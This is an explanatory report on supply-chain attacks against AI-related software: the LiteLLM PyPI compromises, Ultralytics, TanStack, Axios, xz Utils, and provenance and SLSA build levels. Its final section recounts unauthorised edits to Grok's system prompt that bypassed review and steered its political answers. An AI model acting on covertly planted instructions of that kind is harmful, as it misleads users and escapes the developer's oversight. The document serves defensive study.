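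Early reports differed on which build service had leaked the token. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) said it leaked through a GitHub Action, but Dholakia and Jaff wrote that everything was running on CircleCI, a different build service. They are the better source on their own pipeline, and BoostSecurity also connects the theft to CircleCI. If they are right, LiteLLM probably received the malicious 0.69.4 release itself, and the altered trivy-action tags mainly affected other projects.

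### Movable names and exact revisions

If a project's build instructions specify the latest version of a tool, the pipeline runs whatever the tool's makers, or someone with stolen access, published most recently. Specifying a version by its tag can also let in malicious code, because anyone with sufficient access to the tool's repository can move the tag to another commit. After 19 March, a project that had used the same trivy-action tag for a year could have received the attacker's code without changing its build instructions.

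Pinning means specifying an exact commit instead of a tag. Git identifies each commit by a digest of its contents and history, so if an attacker changes the code, the new commit has a different identifier. A pipeline pinned to the old identifier continues to receive the old code. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) recommends pinning build components because tags can be changed to point to different code.

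Pinning has limits. A pinned component may download a second tool by a name that can later point to different code. A project that pins a revision during an attack will keep using the malicious code until somebody notices. Pinned tools also receive no security fixes until someone updates them, and that person has to decide whether the new revision is safe.

Whether users received the malicious LiteLLM also depended on which versions their software allowed. FutureSearch found that 88% of the packages that depend directly on LiteLLM allowed the new versions. Most of these, 1,388 packages, set only a minimum version. Another 283 set no limit, and 383 set an upper limit too high to exclude the malicious versions. Only 209 packages required an exact, safe version.

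Application developers can protect themselves with a lock file, which records the exact version of every package the application uses. But a library's lock file doesn't protect people who install the library. Their installer reads the looser version limits in the library's published description and chooses the newest version of each package that fits.

### Why the digests matched

Version 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC, and version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. Neither had a matching release on GitHub. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attacker seems to have uploaded both directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's release process.

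LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 both collected passwords, cloud credentials and SSH keys and sent them to the attacker. In 1.82.7, the malicious code ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the code could run even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

A Python package contains a list of its files with a digest for each. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) shows that the list in version 1.82.8 included the malicious file and its SHA-256 digest. The attacker had added the file before uploading the package, so checking the digests would not have exposed it. PyPI also supplies a digest of the whole package, which it computes from the upload. An installer that checks its download against that digest can confirm that it has the package PyPI is serving, which on 24 March was malicious.

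In the attack on Cursor's marketplace, the genuine extension was still on Open VSX, so comparing the two could have exposed the altered copy. PyPI had no genuine version 1.82.8 to compare with. A digest would have helped only if it came from before the attack. An installer following a lock file that listed version 1.82.6 and its digest would have refused anything else. But a lock file created that morning might have recorded the malicious package's digest, in which case every later check against that file would have passed.

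### A bug in the malware

The attack was discovered quickly because the attacker made a mistake. The added file in version 1.82.8 started a second copy of Python to do its work. That copy ran the same file when it started, which launched a third copy, and so on until the computer was overloaded.

This happened to an engineer at FutureSearch, a company that makes AI research tools. A plugin in the Cursor editor downloaded LiteLLM as a dependency at 10:58, six minutes after the upload. The engineer saw about 11,000 processes running and forced the laptop to shut down at 11:09. The official advisory on the Openwall security mailing list (2026) credits Callum McMahon with reporting the attack.

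The engineer then investigated with Claude Code, whose first answer was that the strange commands were not malware and probably came from a runaway Claude Code process. After the engineer pressed it to keep looking, it found the malicious file at 11:40. At 11:58 the engineer downloaded a fresh copy from PyPI into an isolated container, confirmed that it contained the same file, and emailed PyPI's security team.

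Users had trouble following the public discussion that day. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reported in a 13:03 update that hundreds of bots had flooded the GitHub issue about the attack and that the repository's owner had closed it as "not planned". FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attacker also controlled the owner's account.

### Quarantine and the length of exposure

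PyPI can quarantine a project while its administrators investigate, so that nobody can install the project and its maintainers can't change it. Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* notes that this blocked every version of LiteLLM, including the safe ones. Quarantine is disruptive for a package this popular, but it stops an attacker who still has a working token from uploading another version. It doesn't help computers that have already installed the malware.

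Published accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM gave about 40 minutes, FutureSearch gave 46 minutes, and Snyk gave about three hours. PyPI reported 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, so the quarantine began at about 13:11 UTC.

PyPI's figure is almost certainly correct. PyPI controlled the quarantine and reported that the first warning came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Counting from 10:39, that is 11:58, exactly when FutureSearch's engineer sent the email. The engineer's successful download at 11:58 also rules out FutureSearch's later claim that the quarantine began at 11:25.

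The difference matters to anyone checking whether they installed the malware. LiteLLM told people to check any installation made before 16:00, by which time PyPI had deleted the packages. But the same page included user-contributed scripts for searching automated build records. By default, these scripts searched only jobs that had started by 12:44, so they would have missed a build that installed the malware in the last 27 minutes before the quarantine.

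PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM. Three days later the same campaign reached telnyx, a package for telephone services. This time, reports from trusted users triggered an automatic quarantine. The quarantine still took 3 hours and 42 minutes, longer than for LiteLLM. Automation can save administrators time, but PyPI still had to wait for enough people to notice and report the malware.

### How many people downloaded it

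PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions before the quarantine. FutureSearch's figure of 46,996 also comes from PyPI's download records but covers only the first 46 minutes. The two counts are broadly consistent, at roughly 800 downloads a minute for PyPI's and 1,000 for FutureSearch's. PyPI compared its count with LiteLLM's usual traffic and estimated that 40% to 50% of installations were fetching the newest version automatically.

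These download counts don't measure the number of victims. Automated builds inflate them, though one download can also end up on several computers. FutureSearch assumes that the malware ran for each of the 23,142 downloads of version 1.82.8 through pip, Python's standard installer. That assumption is too strong, because people can download a package without running it, as FutureSearch's engineer did in the container. The gap between downloads and malware runs is probably larger for version 1.82.7, because many users never load the proxy.

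Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe, according to LiteLLM, because its build used pinned dependencies and not the malicious PyPI packages.

### The rebuilt pipeline

LiteLLM replaced its credentials and paused releases for a week. With help from the security firms Mandiant and Veria Labs, it looked for other tampering. It compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the source code at the corresponding commits and found no differences that suggested an attack.

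The first release from the new pipeline, version 1.83.0, was available by 30 March. Dholakia explained in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that security scans now ran in isolated environments and a separate repository handled releases. LiteLLM had also adopted trusted publishing. It signed its Docker images and planned to add provenance attestations, which PyPI already supported. The project pinned its GitHub build components and planned to wait before adopting new versions of other packages.

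These changes dealt directly with the causes of the March attack. A malicious scanner in the new pipeline would have had no long-lived PyPI token to steal. FutureSearch argued that trusted publishing would have prevented the attack, because the attacker would have needed to take over the build workflow as well. An attacker took over the build workflow seven months later.

### The second compromise, October 2026

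On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's rebuilt pipeline published a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces it to May, when somebody mistakenly put a file containing an internal agent platform's master key in a public repository. Staff noticed, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.

On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The platform needed permission only to propose code changes, but this token gave full control of every repository. The attacker used it to run build jobs that collected more secrets, including two engineers' tokens.

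The attacker then tried to make the release repository take its package from a malicious source. The repository's approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off. A release normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the malicious release and another's to approve it.

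This time the malicious version stayed on PyPI for about 1 hour and 45 minutes. Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Wiz had counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be run with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Criminals use such credentials to run models at the victim's expense. Martin did not identify the October attacker, but reported that Australian police had charged two men accused of belonging to TeamPCP, the group behind the March campaign.

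The new pipeline had worked as designed, but on malicious input. LiteLLM acknowledged that it had "built, signed and published" the release. In November the project replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing, which uses a short-lived credential tied to the build workflow. This removes another secret that an attacker could steal, but it would not have stopped the October release, which came from the project's own pipeline.

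## Signed provenance and the Ultralytics compromise

In December 2024 an attacker published four malicious releases of Ultralytics, a Python library that recognises objects in images. Two of them had valid provenance attestations, because the project's own build pipeline had produced them. The attacker uploaded the other two with a publishing token, and they had no attestations. In 2026 attackers used the same two approaches against the JavaScript projects TanStack and Axios.

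### How a workflow proves its identity

Trusted publishing and provenance attestations both rely on identity tokens, which are short-lived signed statements identifying a build workflow and its repository. A running workflow can request a token from the service that runs it, such as GitHub Actions. The tokens follow the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard, so announcements often describe trusted publishing as publishing "with OIDC".

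For trusted publishing, a maintainer first tells the registry which workflow to accept. On npm, the maintainer enters the GitHub account, repository, workflow filename and environment name, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). An environment is a group of GitHub settings for particular jobs, and it can require a person to approve each run. When the workflow uploads a release, it sends its identity token, and npm accepts the upload if the details match.

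To sign an attestation, the workflow presents an identity token to Sigstore, a free signing service backed by the Linux Foundation's Open Source Security Foundation. The signing works like this:

1. A program in the workflow creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key, with the identity token, to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio.
2. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the workflow.
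3. The program signs a statement containing the artifact's digest and details of the build, then discards the private key.
4. It records the digest, the signature and the certificate in a public transparency log.

The certificate is valid for only 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*. Users can still check the signature years later, because the log lets them confirm that the certificate was valid at the time of signing.

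An attacker who breaks into the project after the build will find no signing key to steal, but one who can run code inside the workflow may be able to get a new certificate in the workflow's name.

npm creates an attestation automatically for every release that a project uploads through trusted publishing. PyPI introduced attestations on 14 November 2024, three weeks before the Ultralytics attack. PyPI (2024) explained that projects get them by default if they use GitHub Actions, trusted publishing and the standard PyPI upload component.

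A release can also have an attestation without trusted publishing. npm's *Generating provenance statements* shows a workflow that logs in with a stored publishing token and adds provenance to the upload. Someone who stole the token could do the same from their own workflow. The attestation would be genuine, but it would name the thief's repository.

### Checking an attestation line by line

Suppose the makers of the imaginary AI extension also publish a command-line tool on npm, and the whole package is the five bytes "hello". The middle column below shows the values a simplified attestation for version 2.4.0 might contain, and the right-hand column shows what the user's installer should compare them with.

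| Line | Value in the attestation | What the installer compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Certificate for release.yml in example/assistant | Sigstore's own public keys, and the workflow it expects |
| SHA-256 digest | 2cf24dba…938b9824 | The digest of the file it has just downloaded |
| Builder | GitHub Actions, on GitHub's machines | Its list of trusted build services |
| Source repository | github.com/example/assistant | The project's official repository |
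| Workflow | release.yml | The workflow the project uses for releases |
| Branch or tag | v2.4.0 | The branches or tags the project releases from |
| Commit | 7fd1a60b… | The commit that the reviewers approved, if it has a record of one |

SLSA's *Build* guidance on verification starts with checking the signature, the digest and the builder. These checks show whether the attestation belongs to the file and how far the installer can trust it. The installer then compares the attestation's remaining fields with the values it expects for the package.

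If an attacker changes "hello" to "hello!" on a download server, the digest no longer matches. If the attacker instead builds the altered program from an unofficial copy of the repository, the digest matches but the repository doesn't. With a stolen publishing token, the attacker can upload the altered program without an attestation, and the installer will detect the problem only if it requires one for this package. But if the attacker adds the exclamation mark during the official build, every line in the table matches.

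The installer also has to get its expected values from a reliable source. It can record the values from the first version it installs and report any later change, which works only if the first version was genuine. The project can declare the values instead, but then the declaration needs protection from an attacker who has taken over the project's account. SLSA suggests requiring two people to approve any change to it. The Go programming language avoids most of this problem by using the source repository's address as the package's name, so a user who asks for a package also specifies where it should come from.

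Even an attestation that matches completely leaves out some of what went into the build. SLSA doesn't require an attestation to list every package the build downloaded, and its format doesn't directly record the build's communication with a cache. Anyone installing the release has to trust the build service to keep an outsider's files from influencing it.

### The build levels in SLSA 1.2

How much trust a build service deserves is the subject of SLSA's build levels. The current version of the framework is 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced in November 2025. SLSA's *Build* track defines four levels:

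- Build L0 has no requirements.
- Build L1 requires provenance that describes how the package was built. Nobody has to sign it, so it helps to find mistakes but is trivial to forge.
- Build L2 requires a hosted build service that creates and signs the provenance. This protects against changes made after the build.
- Build L3 requires the service to keep builds from influencing one another, even within the same project, and to keep the signing secrets away from the steps that the project defines. This protects against tampering during the build.

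Older documents sometimes refer to SLSA 4, the top level of an earlier scale that combined build and source code requirements. Version 1.2 has a separate Source Track, which covers, for example, whether a project enforced code review.

The installer, or whoever checks the attestation, keeps a list of build services and the highest level at which it trusts each one, so a package can't establish its own build level by claiming it in the attestation. Build L3 does not protect against a dishonest employee of the build service, so a user who accepts an L3 attestation is trusting the service's operators as well as its technology.

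### What the Ultralytics attestations revealed

Ultralytics is best known for a family of AI models called YOLO. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the attack took place between 4 and 7 December 2024. The malicious releases were available for more than 12 hours in total and ran XMRig, a program that uses the victim's computer to generate cryptocurrency. TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* reports that a developer warned other users on GitHub about version 8.3.41 on 5 December.

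The attacker got the malicious code into versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 by tampering with a cache that the build used, as somebody probably did at Cline 14 months later. The project's normal workflow then packaged the code and uploaded it through trusted publishing, so the attestations correctly named Ultralytics' repository and workflow. An installer that checked the attestations as in the table would have accepted both releases.

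The attestations were still useful to investigators, as PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains. Investigators could tell from the attestations and Sigstore's log that the existing GitHub workflow had published the two releases, which ruled out a direct upload with a stolen token. The malicious code had to be in the source repository or to have entered during the build, and further investigation led to the cache.

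Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestations, and nothing in the source repository matched them. Investigators concluded that the attacker had uploaded them directly with a PyPI token. The GitHub workflow still had access to the token, which PyPI thought might be left over from before Ultralytics adopted trusted publishing. PyPI does not list versions 8.3.43 and 8.3.44 as affected, so the project seems to have published clean releases in between.

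The project's maintainers could therefore tell from the difference between the two pairs of releases that they had two problems to fix. They had to clear the cache and repair the workflow to stop it from building malicious code, and separately revoke the token, which would otherwise have stayed valid.

Schulz and colleagues attribute all four releases to the compromised workflow. PyPI's account is more convincing, because PyPI could see how each upload arrived. According to Socket, Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, said the attack "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, a security company that helped build PyPI's attestation system, replied that the compromised packages had valid attestations and blamed the project's build pipeline.

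Woodruff was right about the first pair of releases, since the signing worked as designed. Jocher's description is more accurate for the second pair, because the attacker avoided the signing process. But the attacker didn't have to defeat any safeguard to do so, as PyPI lets projects use tokens alongside trusted publishing. PyPI defended this on the grounds that not every build service supports trusted publishing. It planned to look for tokens that projects no longer seemed to need, so that they could be revoked.

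PyPI also noticed that a project could use a GitHub environment for its releases without telling PyPI to require that environment. An attacker could then avoid the environment's rules by starting a different job in the same workflow. This gap did not affect the attack, but PyPI planned a change to address it.

PyPI expected attacks like the second pair of releases to become less effective once installers started recording where a package's releases normally came from. This had not happened by February 2026, when npm users could install Cline's unauthorised release even though it had no attestation.

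### TanStack's malicious releases had valid provenance

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. All 84 had valid provenance attestations, as SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) confirms. The attestations named the correct repository and release workflow, and the main branch.

The attackers began with a pull request. TanStack's *Postmortem* explains that one of the project's automatic jobs built code from outsiders' pull requests and shared a cache with the release workflow. The attackers' code saved altered files in that cache at 11:29 UTC. Two minutes later, the attackers replaced the contents of the pull request with the project's current code, so it appeared to change nothing, and closed it.

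The altered files stayed in the cache for almost eight hours. At 19:15 a maintainer accepted an unrelated bug fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the files from the cache and ran the attackers' code. That code read the workflow's identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. Another accepted change soon started the workflow again, and the attackers published a second malicious version of each package.

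In both cases, the attackers' code had broken the project's tests, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step and failed. The first uploads reached npm at 19:20:39, eight seconds before the run failed.

npm accepted the uploads because trusted publishing identifies the workflow and not the individual step within it. An attestation has the same limit. The workflow line in the table would match whether the release came from the publishing step or from malicious code that ran during a test. TanStack points out that once a project has set up trusted publishing, any code in the workflow can obtain a credential to publish, and nobody reviews the individual releases. It suggests checking for uploads from unexpected steps.

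Several reports overstated the level of TanStack's provenance. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), for example, called the malicious release the first documented npm malware with valid Build L3 provenance. SLSA corrected the claim. The signatures were valid, but npm's built-in provenance reaches only Build L2, which doesn't require builds to be isolated from one another. At Build L3, the service must prevent one build from putting false entries into another's cache and must keep the build's own steps from reaching the signing secrets. The TanStack attackers relied on both putting false entries into the cache and reaching the secrets.

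A build service that met Build L3 would have blocked this attack. Projects on GitHub can reach that level by building their releases with a shared workflow instead of their own. This means trusting whoever controls the shared workflow, as SLSA acknowledges. Build L3 would not have stopped the malicious commit to Amazon Q Developer, because even a perfectly isolated build would have included it.

SLSA notes that checking for the expected build service would not have helped TanStack's users either, because the malicious packages came from that service. An alarm for packages published from failed workflow runs could have revealed the attack within minutes, but only because the attackers carelessly broke the tests. TanStack admits that it was lucky, and that without this mistake the attack might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

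Outside researchers reported the packages about half an hour after the first uploads, according to the postmortem's timeline. The project had no alarm of its own. According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the malware searched each computer that installed a package for secrets including cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and SSH keys. It also looked for other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of them. SLSA counts more than 170 affected packages, some of them from the AI company Mistral.

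### Axios and OpenAI's signing workflow

Six weeks before the TanStack attack, an attacker published malicious versions of Axios without going through its build pipeline. Axios, a JavaScript library for sending requests over the web, has more than 100 million downloads a week, according to SecurityWeek. On 31 March 2026, the attacker used the lead maintainer's compromised npm account to publish versions 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, which gave the attacker remote control of computers that installed them. Both versions were available for a few hours.

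AutoDoc Security Notes' *Last week I told you to check provenance*, a personal blog post, argues that users could have caught the attack because the malicious versions lacked the provenance that genuine Axios releases had. This is probably right for 1.14.1 but less clear for 0.30.4, which belongs to an older series that the project still maintained. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found that npm listed the same account for 0.30.4 as for the maintainers' own 0.30.3. Somebody who compared only those two releases would have seen nothing unusual.

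OpenAI was among the companies that downloaded the malware. Its *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that a GitHub workflow for signing its macOS apps, including ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas browser and the coding agent Codex, installed and ran Axios 1.14.1. The workflow had access to OpenAI's signing certificate and to its credentials for notarization, the check an app must pass at Apple before macOS will open it without a warning.

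An attacker with those secrets could have signed a malicious app that Mac users would have taken for a genuine OpenAI one. OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, based on when it ran and when the workflow received the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway. Users had until 8 May to install newly signed versions of the apps, after which older versions would get no updates and might stop working.

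OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had altered its software or gained access to user data. It checked every notarization that used the old credentials and found only ones it expected. A thief who had signed an app elsewhere and had it notarized would have left a record that matched none of OpenAI's releases. Investigators made a similar check for Ultralytics.

The same check would have been less useful if the malware had altered an app in the workflow before OpenAI signed it, because the signature and notarization would then have belonged to an expected release. OpenAI says it also confirmed that its published software contained no unauthorized changes, which is more relevant evidence against such tampering.

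OpenAI said the compromise was possible because the workflow had not pinned a build component to an exact commit and had set no release delay for new packages. OpenAI doesn't mention provenance, but the workflow would probably have rejected Axios 1.14.1 if it had refused releases with weaker provenance evidence than earlier ones.

### How many packages have provenance

More than 50,000 PyPI projects were using trusted publishing by the end of 2025, and more than 20% of that year's file uploads used it, according to PyPI (2025). These figures give only a rough idea of how many packages have attestations, because not every trusted upload includes one.

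In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) looked for attestations on the latest release of each package on npm, PyPI and the main registries for the Rust and Ruby programming languages. Between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages had one, depending on the registry.

Santos-Grueiro found much higher rates. In the samples, 43% of npm packages and 40% of PyPI packages had provenance on at least one release. The findings are compatible because the studies covered different packages. Santos-Grueiro selected packages with at least four releases since April 2024, and one of the samples favoured projects that publish often, which tend to have automated releases. Solarin and colleagues included every package on each registry, and many of those have had no new release since attestations became available.

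The higher figures are probably closer to what a user who installs popular, active packages would find. Even so, most of the packages in those samples had never had an attestation. An AI tool may depend on hundreds of packages, so a user who insisted on provenance for all of them could install very few tools.

### What installers do when provenance is missing

npm's installer does not require provenance. Users can check it with a separate command, which counts the packages that have verified attestations. In npm's sample output, the command finds valid registry signatures for all 1,267 packages in a project and attestations for 74 of them. It does not report the other 1,193 as a problem.

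An installer can fetch the attestations for any Python package file from PyPI, but PyPI leaves it to the installer to check them. The standard installer, pip, clearly accepts packages without attestations, since otherwise its users could install very little from PyPI.

A more practical rule is to reject a release only if earlier releases of the same package had stronger evidence. The package manager pnpm, an alternative to npm's installer, has offered this rule since November 2025, but users must turn it on. pnpm ranks trusted publishing above provenance alone, and provenance above no evidence. Later versions added a higher rank for releases that a maintainer has approved with a second login factor.

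Santos-Grueiro tested the rule with pnpm 10.29.3 and found that it blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages. Fourteen of these were blocked because of the same release, version 6.3.1 of semver, a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for an older series. In a sample of recently updated packages, the rule blocked 7.6% of installations.

Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 incidents in which attackers had used stolen tokens or accounts to publish 41 malicious releases. The rule flagged only 17 of those releases. In a wider review of npm malware reports, only 17.5% of the attacked packages had earlier evidence that could have been missing from a malicious release.

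The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule by adding evidence. For example, an attacker with a stolen token might have published from their own GitHub workflow and attached its attestation. pnpm compares only the kind of evidence, so it wouldn't have detected that the attestation named a different repository.

An installer could compare the names as well, but comparing them too strictly causes many false alarms. Sigstore's certificates include the branch or tag, so version 2.4.1 of the imaginary tool would have a different identity from version 2.4.0 even if the same workflow had built both. When Santos-Grueiro compared the full identities, 75.8% of packages with at least two signed releases set off an alarm. Accepting any tag from the same workflow should avoid many of these alarms.

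None of the rules Santos-Grueiro tested could distinguish a recent fix that a maintainer had published by hand from an attack with a stolen account. A maintainer can make the distinction easier by publishing every release through the same protected workflow, so that it is reasonable for an installer to reject anything else. npm's *Trusted publishers* recommends that projects turn off token uploads once trusted publishing works. The registry then rejects uploads made with a stolen token, whichever installer users have. This setting, which is also optional, would have stopped the token upload of Cline 2.3.0 but not the TanStack releases.

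Until recently, some npm projects had a practical reason to keep a token, because a package could have only one trusted publishing configuration. This was awkward for projects with separate workflows for test versions and finished releases. In September 2026, GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced that packages could have several.

Neither extension marketplace appears to support provenance attestations. Trusted publishing, which Microsoft has begun to offer, can help a marketplace decide whether to accept an upload, but the user's editor would still need an attestation to check where the file came from. Cline's users can now check the provenance of its command-line tool on npm, but they can't do the same for its editor extension on the marketplaces.

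## Tampering by people with legitimate access: xz Utils and Grok

In the earlier cases, outsiders stole credentials or found ways to influence a build. The person who put a backdoor into xz Utils in 2024 was one of its two maintainers and already had permission to publish releases. In 2025, somebody twice changed the instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok without the company's approval, and xAI attributed at least the first change to an employee.

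An insider is a person who misuses legitimate access to a source, build or release system. Insiders' motives vary widely. The xz attacker prepared for more than two years, while xAI said its employee was trying to help.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

xz Utils is a set of free programs for compressing files. It is not an AI tool, but Linux systems rely on it, and many other programs load its library, liblzma. Lasse Collin had worked on it since 2005 and by 2022 was looking after it as an unpaid hobby.

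In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless change to the project's mailing list. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) traces what followed through the project's emails and commits. Jia Tan sent more changes, which look fine in retrospect. In April 2022, a person called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was too slow to accept them, although Collin had already accepted four. Another person, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin explained that long-term mental health problems were limiting the work. Kumar replied that Collin was choking the project, and Ens suggested handing part of it to somebody else.

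By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". Cox thinks it likely that the attacker invented the people who complained, and that the pressure worked. The first claim is convincing, because the journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else, even in leaked data. The effect of the pressure is less clear, because Collin had mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, before the harshest messages, and Jia Tan was doing useful work for an overloaded volunteer.

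*On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) dates the first commit that Jia Tan merged alone to December 2022. In March 2023 Jia Tan published their first release and arranged to receive bug reports from a Google service that automatically tests open-source programs. In January 2024 Jia Tan moved the project's website to GitHub, which gave them control of the site. Any new maintainer might have taken these steps.

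The attacker may also have used a third false name. In June 2023 somebody called Hans Jansen contributed a feature that chooses between versions of a function when liblzma starts, and the backdoor later depended on it. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) leaves open whether the contribution was genuine, but notes that the account had little other activity and contributed nothing after the attack came to light. In March 2024 Jansen also asked the Linux distribution Debian to adopt the backdoored version, which makes an innocent explanation unlikely.

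### How the release archives differed from the repository

An open-source project often publishes its source code both in a repository and as a release archive, a compressed file that a maintainer prepares for each version. Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora often build their packages from the archive. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, explains that this practice is older than Git. It also lets maintainers include pre-generated files, so the distribution needs fewer tools to build the program.

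An archive that nobody has tampered with can therefore differ a lot from its repository. Kekalainen's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* compares the two for xz 5.8.1, a clean later release. The archive leaves out the settings for automatic tests on GitHub and adds many files, including a configuration script of more than 26,000 lines. A distribution that rejected every archive with extra files would reject much legitimate software.

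Jia Tan divided the backdoor between the two places. On 23 February 2024 they added what looked like test data to the repository. Testing a compression program requires sample files, including damaged ones, that nobody can review by reading. Long before Jia Tan arrived, the project's notes had explained that many of the samples were handmade and that no better source existed. The new files hid the malicious code. One clue was that no test in version 5.6.0 used them.

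The part that activated this code was only in the archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. It was a copy of a standard file that helps prepare a build, with fewer than 30 lines changed. When a distribution built xz on its own machines, those lines unpacked and ran a script hidden in the test files, and the script added the malicious code to liblzma.

Anyone reading the repository would have found odd test files that did nothing. GitHub also automatically provides a copy of the repository's source code with each release, and this copy lacked the altered file. Version 5.6.0 was therefore available as two source archives, only one of which produced a backdoored library.

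Kekalainen, a Debian developer, concluded that a diligent colleague could not reasonably have spotted the altered file. New build files of this kind are normal, and even legitimate ones are very hard to read. The altered file did give its revision number as 30, when the genuine one was at 3. A program could have compared the file with the published standard copies, but Kekalainen considers that an unreasonable amount of extra checking.

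### How Andres Freund found the backdoor

The attacker targeted the SSH server, which accepts remote logins and doesn't normally use liblzma. But Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified the server to work with systemd, which manages a Linux computer's services, and systemd's library loaded liblzma. Once loaded into the server, the malicious code replaced a function that checks login keys, so an attacker with a particular secret key could run commands without logging in.

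Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, was running Debian's development version. He noticed that SSH logins were using a lot of processor time, and that Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, was reporting problems in liblzma. He measured about 0.8 seconds for a failed login with the backdoored library and 0.3 seconds without it. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, writes that he first suspected Debian's package, then found the problem in the xz project's own archives.

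He alerted Debian privately on 28 March 2024 and published his findings the next day. The backdoor had been in Debian's development version for about a month and had shipped in test versions of Fedora, but it had reached few ordinary users.

The attacker had made the malicious code hard to investigate. The script added it only when someone built a Debian or Red Hat type of package for one common kind of processor, so a developer who built xz in the ordinary way would have got a clean library. When other people also reported the Valgrind errors in early March, Jia Tan published a false fix and then replaced the test files. Jia Tan said the old files contained random data from Jia Tan's own computer and the new ones would be easier to reproduce, which sounds like good practice.

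Kekalainen believes that the backdoor would most likely have stayed hidden for months or years if it hadn't slowed SSH down. That estimate may be too long, because on 5 March the systemd developers accepted a change that stopped their library from loading liblzma. The change would apparently have defeated this attack once distributions adopted it.

### What the valid signature showed

Collin confirmed in *xz backdoor* (2024) that Jia Tan had created and signed both malicious archives. The distributions already had Jia Tan's key. Björn Persson pointed out on a Fedora mailing list that Fedora's xz package had included it since May 2023. A check of version 5.6.0 against that key would have correctly succeeded.

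Kekalainen points out that users must also find out whose key made a signature. Users who did so for xz could still have installed the backdoor, because the key belonged to a maintainer. More elaborate signature checks would not have helped either. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) examines the xz attack and concludes that an installer has no cryptographic reason to refuse a genuine signature from a key it trusts.

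The signature did show that nobody had swapped the archive on a download server, as somebody later did on Cursor's cache. But it did not show whether the archive matched the repository. Users could easily have assumed that the two matched, because the same maintainer was responsible for both and a "good signature" message gave them little reason to open the archive and compare them.

### The changes to Grok's system prompt

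Grok is available on its own website and on the social network X, where it replies to users' posts. Like other chatbots, it works from a system prompt, a set of written instructions that its developer, xAI, places before each conversation. Anyone who can edit the prompt on xAI's servers can change how Grok answers every user.

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused xAI's owner, Elon Musk, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation, and that the company removed it as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change.

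At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt for the version of Grok that replies on X. Grok then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk’s xAI tries to explain Grok’s South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change unauthorised and said it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said its existing review process for prompt changes was "circumvented in this incident".

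xAI promised three things:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, starting immediately.
- It would add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to respond at any hour to bad answers that its automatic systems had missed.

If both of xAI's accounts are accurate, reviewers could have stopped the February change but overlooked it, while the May change bypassed them. The second promise addresses only the May failure, because software can block an unapproved prompt but can't make a reviewer notice a problem in one. xAI didn't explain how the person got around the review in May, so outsiders can't judge what kind of check would have been enough.

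### A change with no file to inspect

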